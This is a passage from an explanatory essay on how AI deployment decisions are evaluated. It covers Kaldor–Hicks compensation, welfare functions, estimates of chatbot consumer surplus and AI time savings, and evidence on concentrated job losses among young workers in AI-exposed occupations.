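# Total Benefit and Concentrated Loss: How AI Deployment Decisions Are Evaluated

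## How gains and losses are added up

When a company releases an AI system or changes its price, it affects many people. Some save time or money, while others lose work, pay more than before, or rely on a system that fails them. Judging the decision as a whole requires combining these effects, usually with an *aggregate metric*, a single number that adds or averages effects over everyone counted.

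An aggregate metric can rise while a few people lose a great deal. A *concentrated loss* is a large loss per person that falls on few people, as opposed to a small loss spread over many. A *distributional check* is any step in an evaluation that shows or limits who gains and who loses. Economists debated such checks long before language models existed, with much of the debate taking place in welfare economics, which studies when one state of affairs is better for a society than another, and in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or interests into a single collective judgement.

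### A case with 1,000 people

Suppose that a deployment affects 1,000 people. Of these, 990 gain $100 each and 10 lose $8,000 each. The total is

990 × $100 − 10 × $8,000 = $99,000 − $80,000 = +$19,000,

or $19 per person on average. Now take two versions of the case. In version A the ten losers earn $20,000 a year and everyone else earns $60,000. In version B all 1,000 people earn $60,000. The loss comes to 40% of a year's income in version A and about 13% in version B, while each winner gains about a sixth of one percent. The total is +$19,000 either way.

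The figures are invented to leave no uncertainty about who gains or by how much, so any remaining disagreement is about how to add up the gains and losses.

### Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks

The least controversial standard in welfare economics is the *Pareto improvement*, which is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The deployment fails this standard because it makes ten people worse off, but nearly every other change fails it too. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that under private enterprise any ordinary change of economic policy moves prices, which helps one side of a market and hurts the other.

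Economists found a way to judge overall gain without comparing one person's welfare with another's in a dispute over the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal gave consumers cheaper bread and cost landowners money. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could say the country had gained only by treating the people affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins had already persuaded many economists that they had no scientific basis for doing that. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary. It was enough to show that consumers could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off. Whether they should actually pay was "a political question", a phrase Allan Feldman quotes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the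 Law. Hicks took up the same idea a few months later.

A change passes the *Kaldor–Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The 1,000-person deployment passes. If each of the 990 winners paid $80.81, the ten losers would each recover their $8,000 and each winner would still be $19.19 ahead. The deployment would be a Pareto improvement only if these payments were made. Otherwise, ten people would each lose $8,000 that the winners could have repaid.

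Hicks wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and he complained that progress without it had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". But he denied that compensation is always due. One reason to refuse it is that the losers should have allowed for the risk. Hicks thought this reason "probably a decisive consideration" for ordinary changes that raise productivity, including inventions. It is unclear whether an illustrator who trained in 2015 should have allowed for image generators.

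If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and the weaker test adds nothing. If they do not, the fact that they could does not by itself explain why the change is good. *The Ethics Behind Efficiency* (Wight, 2017) argues that a rule approving any change in which winners gain more than losers lose is ethically palatable only where basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability are already in place. On this view, the test's authority depends on facts about the society that are not counted in the sum of gains and losses.

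### Putting a price on a gain or a loss

To run the test, an analyst needs each person's gain or loss in money. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay for something. *Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the smallest payment a person would take to give something up. *Consumer surplus* is users' willingness to pay for a product minus what they actually pay. A user who would pay up to $35 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $15 a month. If the company raised the price to $30, the surplus would shrink to $5.

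The Kaldor–Hicks test measures a winner's gain as the most that person could pay after the change and still be as well off as before. It measures a loser's loss as the least compensation that would leave that person as well off as before, which is a willingness-to-accept (WTA) figure. The $8,000 in the worked case is meant in this sense.

The total can depend heavily on which of the two measures the analyst uses for losses. Suppose the ten people lose jobs instead of cash, and each would need $8,000 to make up for the loss but has only $2,000 to spend on preventing it. An analyst who asked what they would pay to keep their jobs would record a loss of $20,000 instead of $80,000, and the total would rise to +$79,000 even though nobody's situation had changed. People's means limit what they can pay, but not what they would need to receive. Economists have shown that the available money measures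 give similar results for many ordinary price changes, but losing a livelihood is not an ordinary price change.

Adding up gains and losses can give contradictory results even when the figures for each person are good. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one situation to another and the move back can both pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. In his example, the total quantity of one good rises and that of another falls, and in either direction the person who gains could compensate the other with goods. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a contradiction can arise even when total quantities stay the same. In his example, goods pass between two people, relative prices shift as a result, and the sum of the money measures is positive in both directions. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, such contradictions are the rule in the general case, but they disappear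 if relative prices stay constant. The 1,000-person case assumes constant relative prices, which may be close enough for one product in a large economy but is a substantial assumption for a technology that changes wages across whole occupations.

Compensation may also be impossible to deliver. In *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, Baqaee and Burstein (2025) built a measure of productivity that rises only if the economy could leave every household at least as well off as before and still have resources to spare. They applied it to the effect of China's rise on the United States. For the same trade shock, the effect was positive when workers could move between sectors or the government could transfer money without reducing efficiency, but negative when workers had to stay in narrow industries and redistribution was impossible or would greatly reduce efficiency. Kaldor's question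 of whether the winners *could* compensate the losers therefore depends on the means of compensation, and a positive dollar total alone does not settle it.

### What a dollar total assumes

Even if we set these difficulties aside and assume the deployment does leave $19,000 over, concluding that it is a good thing requires treating a dollar as equally important whoever gains or loses it. Baqaee and Burstein explain that policy analysts like this convention because it looks objective and is easy to communicate. But Hicks had already compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles, and observed that no one can combine their readings without weights. He wrote that equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest".

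An analyst cannot avoid using weights, because simply adding up dollars gives everybody a weight of one. Hicks added that Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, the leading economists of the older school, did not adjust their totals for the different value of money to rich and poor, although by their own principles they plausibly should have.

Measuring gains and losses by willingness to pay also favours richer people before any adding starts, because they can pay more for the same thing. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, takes an example from research on criminal justice. If residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay more than residents of a poor one for the same protection, an analysis based on willingness to pay favours moving police officers from the poor neighbourhood to the rich one. The analysis counts every dollar equally but gives the rich residents' safety more weight,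 because they would pay more for it.

The alternative is to compare well-being directly, with a *social welfare function*: a rule that turns everyone's well-being levels into a ranking of outcomes. In symbols,

W = F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where uᵢ is the well-being of person i and a higher W means a better outcome. Different choices of F embody different views. The utilitarian function adds: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it by imagining people who do not know which position in society they will occupy, think each equally likely, and choose what is best for them in expectation. The philosopher John Rawls, starting from a similar thought experiment, favoured the position of the worst off, which economists usually write as W = min(u₁, …, uₙ). Under that rule the deployment is a change for the worse in both versions, since the lowest income falls from $20,000 to $12,000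 in version A and from $60,000 to $52,000 in version B. Adding dollars amounts to the utilitarian function plus one more premise, that an extra dollar produces the same well-being in everyone.

Robbins would have objected that both Harsanyi's sum and Rawls's minimum require comparing well-being across people, which he thought impossible. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in 1938. The objection is serious, but it doesn't give defenders of dollar totals the support they need. If he was right, no one can say that the 990 gained more well-being than the ten lost, so a total of +$19,000 cannot show that the deployment made things better overall. It shows only that money was available for compensation, and any stronger conclusion depends on the comparison Robbins rejected.

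Comparisons of gains and losses between people can be less exact than the objection suggests. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose enjoyment of the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of all the other Romans. We can be confident of that without placing everyone's feelings on a common scale. Sen calls this partial comparability and reports that rather limited amounts of it often suffice for a decision. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, goes further and defends full numerical comparisons, using Francis Edgeworth's old proposal that the unit be the smallest increment of happiness a person can perceive. Forming a view about version A does not require full numerical comparisons.

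### Poor losers and large losses

Most people who dislike the deployment in version A would probably object that the losers are poor and that each of them loses a lot. These are separate objections. Version B keeps the large losses, but its losers earn as much as everyone else. A third version has poor losers with small losses: 800 people who earn $20,000 lose $100 each, and 200 people who earn $60,000 gain $495 each.

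| | Losers' income | Number of losers | Loss per person | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | $20,000 | 10 | $8,000 | +$19,000 |
| Version B | $60,000 | 10 | $8,000 | +$19,000 |
| Poor losers, small losses | $20,000 | 800 | $100 | +$19,000 |

Someone who objects to making the poor worse off so that better-off people can gain should be troubled by the last row, but has no particular reason to object to version B. Someone who thinks that no one should suffer a severe setback so that hundreds of others can have $100 will object to version B, and not particularly to the last row.

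Each complaint needs a different tool. A *distributional weight* is a multiplier on a person's gain or loss, usually higher for poorer people. Weights set by starting income can reverse the verdict on version A, but not on version B, where everyone starts with the same income and so has the same weight. A cap on what any one person may lose treats versions A and B alike, and it permits the third arrangement as long as the cap is above $100. This division between the tools is not exact. A person who drops from $60,000 to $52,000 ends up poorer, so a welfare function applied to final incomes also reflects part of the size of the loss. It does not capture everything people mean when they say a loss was too much to ask of one person.

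Without this distinction, an evaluator could also be falsely reassured. Comparing average effects for low-income and high-income users may be a good distributional check, but an evaluator who ran it in version B would find nothing.

### Where totals enter decisions about AI

A total or an average can enter an AI decision at three points. One is the *benefit claim*, a statement of what a system is worth to the public, for instance in consumer surplus or hours saved. For the 1,000-person deployment, a truthful benefit claim could be "$19,000 in net benefits" or "$19 per person". A claim covering only the users who gained would be $99,000.

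Another is the *release assessment*, the tests and judgements a company uses to decide whether to deploy. The aggregate is often a rate rather than a sum of money. If the ten losses came from the system's errors, an assessor might report that the system worked for 99% of the people affected. That figure would be the same whether each error cost $80 or $80,000.

The last is the *training objective*, the quantity that a model is trained to increase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's choices between its answers. These choices are more like votes than dollar amounts. If the 1,000 people could each choose whether to have the deployment, 990 would choose it, even if the ten losses were $10,000 each and the dollar total had fallen to −$1,000. As Sen points out, ballots record how each person ranks the options, but not how one person's gain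 compares with another's loss. A count of preferences therefore omits even the difference between $100 and $8,000, which a dollar total includes, unless the developers collect information on how much is at stake for each person and build it into the objective.

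## How the benefits of AI are totalled

In 2026 a group of economists estimated that AI chatbots are worth $172 billion a year to their users in the United States. A working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) valued the working time that AI saves across 86 countries at $2.7 trillion a year. A company could cite either figure to defend a release. Each is calculated by multiplying a few quantities, and the choice of quantities determines which gains and losses the total can include.

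### What it would take to give up chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated consumer surplus by offering people money to give up generative AI. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American adults who had used it, and kept 1,908 responses after cleaning the data. They offered each respondent a single sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, to give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month, starting the next morning. Respondents answered yes or no.

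The benefits of AI can be estimated by asking users for the smallest payment they would take to give it up. This willingness-to-accept question suits people who already have the product, and their answers already account for its price. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* explains that someone who gives up a $20 subscription saves the $20, so the smallest payment they would take equals their surplus, the value they get beyond the price.

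No respondent ever stated a value. A yes to $50 shows only that access was worth $50 or less to that person. To get from yes-or-no answers to values, the researchers fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of accepting rises with the offer p:

Pr(accept $p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)).

α and β are the values that best fit the answers, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. One minus the probability of acceptance is the share of users who would keep their access at each price, which gives a demand curve. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, e^(−α/β), which was about $11.40 a month.

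The mean takes another step. Go up the demand curve a dollar at a time and note what share of users would still refuse. Adding up those shares gives the average amount a user would need, because someone who holds out for $106 counts once at each of the 106 dollars along the way. This sum is the area under the curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues computed it from $0 to $500 and got $124.50 a month. They then multiplied:

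$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year.

The number of users comes from separate research, which estimated that 56% of adults use generative AI. The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March and the growth came from new users.

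### The mean, the median and the cap

The mean is about eleven times the median, which the Lab takes as a sign that a small number of users get outsized value. These two published figures imply a β of about 0.41, which determines how skewed the fitted curve is. On that curve, roughly 29% of users would refuse $100 to go a month without AI, and those users account for more than 90% of the $172 billion.

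Because β is below 1, the demand curve falls so slowly that the area under it has no limit, and the mean is finite only because the calculation stops at $500. With the same curve, stopping at $200 would have given a total of about $90 billion, and stopping at $1,000 about $280 billion. The researchers describe the $500 cap as conservative because 12% of respondents refused even that offer. But the fitted curve has about 17% of users refusing it, so the curve is probably too high near the cap, which would inflate the total. The survey is good evidence that a minority of users value chatbots very highly, but it is much weaker evidence of the amounts, which the total depends on.

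Multiplying the median by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year, compared with $172 billion. The $16 billion is what the total would be if every user valued chatbots as much as the typical user does, not the actual total. Suppose five users would need $1, $4, $11, $106 and $500 to give up their chatbots. Buying out all five would cost $622, which is five times their mean of $124.40. Five times their median is $55, which would not be enough to buy out the group. For a reader who wants to know what chatbots are worth to an ordinary user, the median of $11.40 a month is clearer than the $16 billion.

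The median doesn't show concentrated losses either. In the 1,000-person case, the median effect is a gain of $100, and it would still be $100 if each of the ten losers lost a million dollars.

### Losses that the surplus figure cannot contain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues screened out people who had never used generative AI. Their lowest offer was $1, and their curve assigns every user a value above zero. The survey therefore had no way to record anyone as worse off because AI exists, and the total could not have been negative.

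The calculation leaves out an illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators and avoids the tools. If she does use them, it may count her as a beneficiary, because the offer concerned only her own access while everyone else kept theirs. If her clients now expect work at the speed AI allows, she might want $500 to go without it for a month, even though she would prefer that nobody had it. The researchers found that using AI at work was associated with a higher valuation, by about $9 a month at the median. Much of that presumably reflects real help, but some may reflect the disadvantage of falling behind other people who use AI, and the survey cannot separate the two.

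The questionnaire also covered losses, with a question about how likely the respondent's job was to disappear within five years because of new technology. About 4% answered "very likely" and 16% "somewhat likely", but the surplus formula does not include these answers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that their study is "not a full welfare analysis". They leave out what producers earn beyond their costs, as well as externalities, which are effects that the user's own valuation misses, such as digital addiction, gains or losses of expertise, and changes in the rate of scientific discovery. They also say the figure may be too low, because users might lose more from a year without AI than from twelve separate months without it, and respondents may have forgotten the AI built into search engines and customer service. People answering a hypothetical question online may also behave differently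 when real money is at stake, though it is less clear whether this makes the figure too high or too low.

The valuations show how gains are distributed, but not losses. Holding other characteristics constant, regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', and men's was about $9 higher than women's. Higher-income users valued the tools more in a simple comparison, but the link faded once the researchers accounted for how much people used them. The bias towards richer people that Manski found in willingness to pay is therefore weak here, perhaps because nobody needs money to turn down an offer.

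### From hours saved to $2.7 trillion

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, the IMF working paper, start from work tasks. Their data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, for which the AI company Anthropic samples about a million conversations at a time with its model Claude. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Fan and Nguyen then put a wage on the time saved. For each task, the weekly *labour cost equivalent* is

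share of conversations × all AI conversations per week × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage.

The worked example is modifying existing software, which made up 4.276% of conversations in February 2026. With 800 million AI conversations a week across all companies' products, about 34.2 million are on this task. A person alone would need 3.54 hours and a person with AI 0.30 hours, so AI saves 3.24 hours per conversation, or about 111 million hours a week. At $50.89 an hour, the week's saving is $5.64 billion, or $293 billion over a year. Summing over tasks and countries, at each country's own wages, gives the $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of the 86 countries' combined GDP.

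Fan and Nguyen estimated the 800 million weekly conversations from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users. They assumed that half of these users are active on a given day and hold three conversations each. That makes about 200 million conversations a week, which they divided by an assumed 25% market share. Less generous assumptions lower the total benefit to $1.6 trillion, and more generous ones raise it to $6.1 trillion.

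The hours are also estimates, made by Claude. To test how much this matters, Fan and Nguyen recalculated the total using the extreme ends of each task's confidence interval, and it stayed between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. However, this test would not detect a consistent bias in Claude's estimates. The intervals shrink as the number of conversations grows, as sampling error does, averaging 89% of the estimate for tasks with 10 to 50 conversations and 6% for tasks with over 5,000. They would be just as narrow if Claude overstated the time people need on every task by half.

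The calculation also treats every conversation as a success. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) adjusted a related figure for failures. It had estimated AI's effect on American productivity growth at 1.8 percentage points a year. When its researchers multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate at the task, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for businesses' automated use.

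The formula values time saved at a wage, so an hour counts for more where wages are higher. This helps explain why high-income countries account for 96% of the total. The formula applies a wage even when nobody was being paid for the work. For example, one of the tasks is helping students with coursework, at 2.52 hours saved per conversation. When a student asks Claude for that help, the formula values the time as if a paid education worker had provided it.

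For concentrated losses, the most important feature of the measure is that it gives an hour saved the same value whatever happens to the worker. If AI saves 2,080 hours of software work, a full working year, at $50.89 an hour, the labour cost equivalent is about $105,850. The total includes that same benefit whether the developers spend the time on other projects, go home earlier, or see one of their number dismissed, in which case that person loses exactly $105,850 in salary. Fan and Nguyen state that their measure leaves out job displacement and falling wages, and they call it an open question whether workers or firms will keep the gains. They also point out that it does not deduct the costs of subscriptions, energy or infrastructure.

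### How the concentration index works

Fan and Nguyen's second measure, the AI concentration index, shows whether the time savings fall mainly in high-paid or low-paid occupations. They adapted it from an index that health economists use to measure inequality in health:

ACI = (2/μ) × Σ gₛ (Rₛ − ½) eₛ.

Here gₛ is an occupation's share of all hours saved, and eₛ is its share of employment. Rₛ is the occupation's place in the country's wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, measured at the midpoint of the band its workers occupy. The scaling factor μ is the sum of gₛeₛ. Time saved moves the index towards 1 if it falls in the upper half of the ranking and towards −1 if it falls in the lower half.

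Suppose a country has three occupations of equal size. Food service, the lowest paid, gets 10% of the hours saved, administration gets 20% and software gets 70%. Their ranks are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and μ is 1/3. Administration sits exactly in the middle and contributes nothing, so

ACI = 6 × [0.10 × (−1/3) × 1/3 + 0.70 × (1/3) × 1/3] = 0.4.

The United States scores 0.49 on the index. Professionals make up 23% of its workers and account for 84% of the hours saved, while the lower-paid 65% of workers account for about 11%. Tanzania scores 0.98 because fewer than 5% of its workers are professionals, and almost all of the savings are in professional work. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries as use spread from software into education, sales and office work.

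The formula gives large occupations extra weight because it multiplies gₛ, which is already a share of all hours, by employment. The example with equal occupations doesn't show this effect. If hours saved in the United States exactly matched employment, the index should be zero, but it comes to 0.11 with the employment shares that Fan and Nguyen publish. Without the extra weight, the American score would be 0.44, which would still contrast clearly with Tanzania's.

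Scores close to 1 also need to be read with caution, because some of the measured concentration may come from how few conversations there were to classify. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds the details of any task with too few conversations in a country, so where Claude has few users, probably only the most common tasks are reported. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow throughout, every conversation fell into a single occupational group.

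The index also classifies work by task, regardless of who is doing it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), an analysis of interviews with Claude users, mentions a landscaper who was building a music application. His hours would count as software work, near the top of the wage ranking. A high score also does not prove that well-paid workers are better off. If firms respond to the time savings by employing fewer professionals, the index would be just as high, and the high score would indicate who is most at risk.

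### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already publish breakdowns, most of which describe usage. Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's share of use, for instance, is 2.1 times its share of that population. Within the United States, the top five states had half of all use and 38% of the working-age population, though the gap between states had narrowed since August 2025. Anthropic's public dashboard covers every US state and hundreds of occupations. OpenAI published a report on business customers in August 2026 that breaks usage down by seniority and job function. Early-career employees used ChatGPT most and executives least, according to *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026).

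Usage is an ambiguous sign of benefit. Anthropic's January report estimates how much of a worker's day Claude could successfully handle, and data entry workers rank among the highest. For them, a high figure could mean that their job becomes easier or that they lose it. OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful association between usage and revenue per employee. But as Forlini points out, the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so they could not reflect its effect.

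The companies publish less about gains, and much of what they publish relies on users' own reports. OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day. In the same announcement, OpenAI asked "who gets what slice?" of a growing economy. It gave no figures in answer, but said it would spend a year working with outside economists on ways to measure AI's effect on jobs and productivity. Anthropic has gone further, using Claude to rate each interviewee's account of their productivity on a seven-point scale. Its researchers found the largest gains in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations.

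Anthropic also looked at who benefits from the gains, the question Fan and Nguyen leave open. About a quarter of the interviews indicated who did. In those interviews, 80% of senior professionals described benefits to themselves, compared with 60% of early-career workers. A tenth of everyone who identified a beneficiary said that their employers or clients now expected more work and received it. This evidence is useful, but everyone interviewed had a personal Claude account, and Anthropic acknowledges that people using Claude through their employer might be more likely to say that the employer benefits.

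On losses, the surveys mostly record fears rather than actual losses. A fifth of the people interviewed were concerned about economic displacement, and people in the occupations that use Claude most mentioned the threat to their own jobs three times as often as people in the occupations that use it least. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a more structured survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their Claude use. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, and more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. Only 12% of the sample were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. The researchers also dropped anyone with fewer than five Claude sessions in the period, so the sample would miss a person who had lost a job and cancelled their subscription.

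*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions while output per person has risen. A survey of Claude users would miss the loss to rejected applicants unless they happened to be Claude users themselves.

Anthropic's January report contains one estimate of harm by occupation that does not depend on anyone's opinion. It removes the tasks that people already bring to Claude from each job and examines what remains. Travel agents, for example, would lose itinerary planning but keep ticketing and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep negotiation. The calculation shows which jobs might become less skilled, but does not estimate how much pay would change.

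Estimates of monetary losses exist for possible futures. In its June 2026 Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the central challenge is making sure "the gains are widely shared". Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) then modelled who would gain and lose by 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They divided American workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, and all others. Their three scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached.

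| Difference from a 2030 without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost a tenth while total pay in cognitive occupations falls by almost a third. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, says that knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in the scenarios with the fastest growth.

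Korinek and colleagues run a version of the Kaldor–Hicks test. In their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. The scenario therefore passes, although they note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent. With different but still plausible settings, in which AI mostly replaces workers and capital is slow to expand, GDP rises by 7.2% and compensation would use up 84% of the gain. If raising and paying out the money wasted 19 cents for every dollar delivered, nothing would be left. Whether this scenario passes would then depend on the cost of redistribution, the point raised by Baqaee and Burstein.

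The model still divides workers into only two groups. It gives every employed worker in a group the same wage, and a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other economists have found displaced workers often lose the value of their experience and take a pay cut. If a translator never regained half her former income, her group's average would not show it, just as the average gain of $19 does not show the ten losers.

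## Who bears the losses

A total can hide concentrated losses, but this is a problem only if such losses occur. To identify them, researchers need to know how many people lost and how much each person lost. Most studies of AI's effects measure neither, and instead estimate the average effect on a group, such as young workers or Texan households. The most detailed evidence is about jobs.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

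*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of their work a language model could take over or speed up, and divided them into fifths.

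Employment as a whole held up. It grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

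The 19% is the gap between the number of exposed jobs young workers held and the number they would have held if exposed occupations had kept pace with the others. It does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths. By June 2026, those 57 jobs had become 51 and the other 43 had become 47, so the total fell from 100 jobs to 98. With growth of 10%, the 57 exposed jobs would have become 63, which is 12 more than the actual number. Those 12 jobs are 19% of 63.

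This could happen without any dismissals, because hiring fell behind. Young workers resigned or were dismissed less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The losers are therefore mostly people whom employers never hired, and payroll records do not include them. Some may have found similar pay in another occupation and lost little, while others may have lost the start of a career, and the 19% figure would be the same in either case.

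### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did comes from how people use Claude. Young people's employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in how often users hand whole tasks to the model. This pattern weakens steadily with age. Where people mostly work alongside the model, employment was flat or rising.

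The result weakens most when the researchers adjust for education. In firms they could observe since 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points, with a standard error of 5, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Graduate jobs may have weakened for some unrelated reason. It may also be that AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

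Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners at a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, put the rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure at 0.77. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they modelled each kind of exposure separately, exposure two standard deviations higher predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published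 on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work.

Remote work explains less in other data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their 18-point difference fell only to 15. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey. In that survey, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure, and at least half of that decline remained after adjusting for remote work. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Dominski and colleagues found declines of only 3 to 5% over periods ending in 2025, so an effect that grew in 2026 would look small in Lambert and Schindler's data, which end in 2025.

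Dominski and colleagues found that the decline was mostly among young people without a degree, in office and customer service work. Technical occupations, which have had most of the public attention, contributed little to it. In the same exposed occupations, graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used public data to compare young and older workers' employment in exposed industries and elsewhere. Young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%. But the same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession, both long before AI chatbots were in common use. In those earlier slumps, exposed industries also shed older workers, whereas recently their numbers seem to have held up. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute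 the decline to AI, but they do not rule it out.

### Denmark, Australia and other countries

Most of these studies infer AI use from what an occupation involves, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they used it. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in earnings between workers who had taken up chatbots and similar workers who had not. The difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%.

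The decline among young workers in exposed occupations also appears in Denmark, but workplaces there that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers any more than other workplaces did. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, and I would give it more weight if the records ran later than December 2024.

According to Dominski and colleagues, reasoning models came into wide use at work only in January 2025, and AI agents a year later. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also inherently misses some losses. If a company replaces its translation agency with a chatbot, the agency loses the work whether or not it uses chatbots itself.

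Other Nordic studies had results similar to those of the Danish one. *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Facius and Iacono, found no robust evidence of displacement among young Norwegians up to March 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*, by Kauhanen and Rouvinen, repeated the American payroll analysis on Finnish income records and found no displacement by AI.

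The evidence from Australia is a little less clear. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, found that employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 9.5% in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and February 2026. In the department's model, employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure was about 2% below its earlier trend, but the result was not statistically significant under two other measures of exposure. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of older people. *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?*, a summary of a study of Australian payroll records up to October 2025, reports almost no link between exposure and pay. However, hiring was weaker in exposed clerical jobs, and the link between exposure and weaker hiring was much steeper for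 younger workers. These are roughly the jobs in which Dominski and colleagues found the American decline.

The foreign results make it unlikely that there was a large effect everywhere before 2025. They provide much weaker evidence about 2026, when the American gap was widest.

### Novices who gain and novices nobody hires

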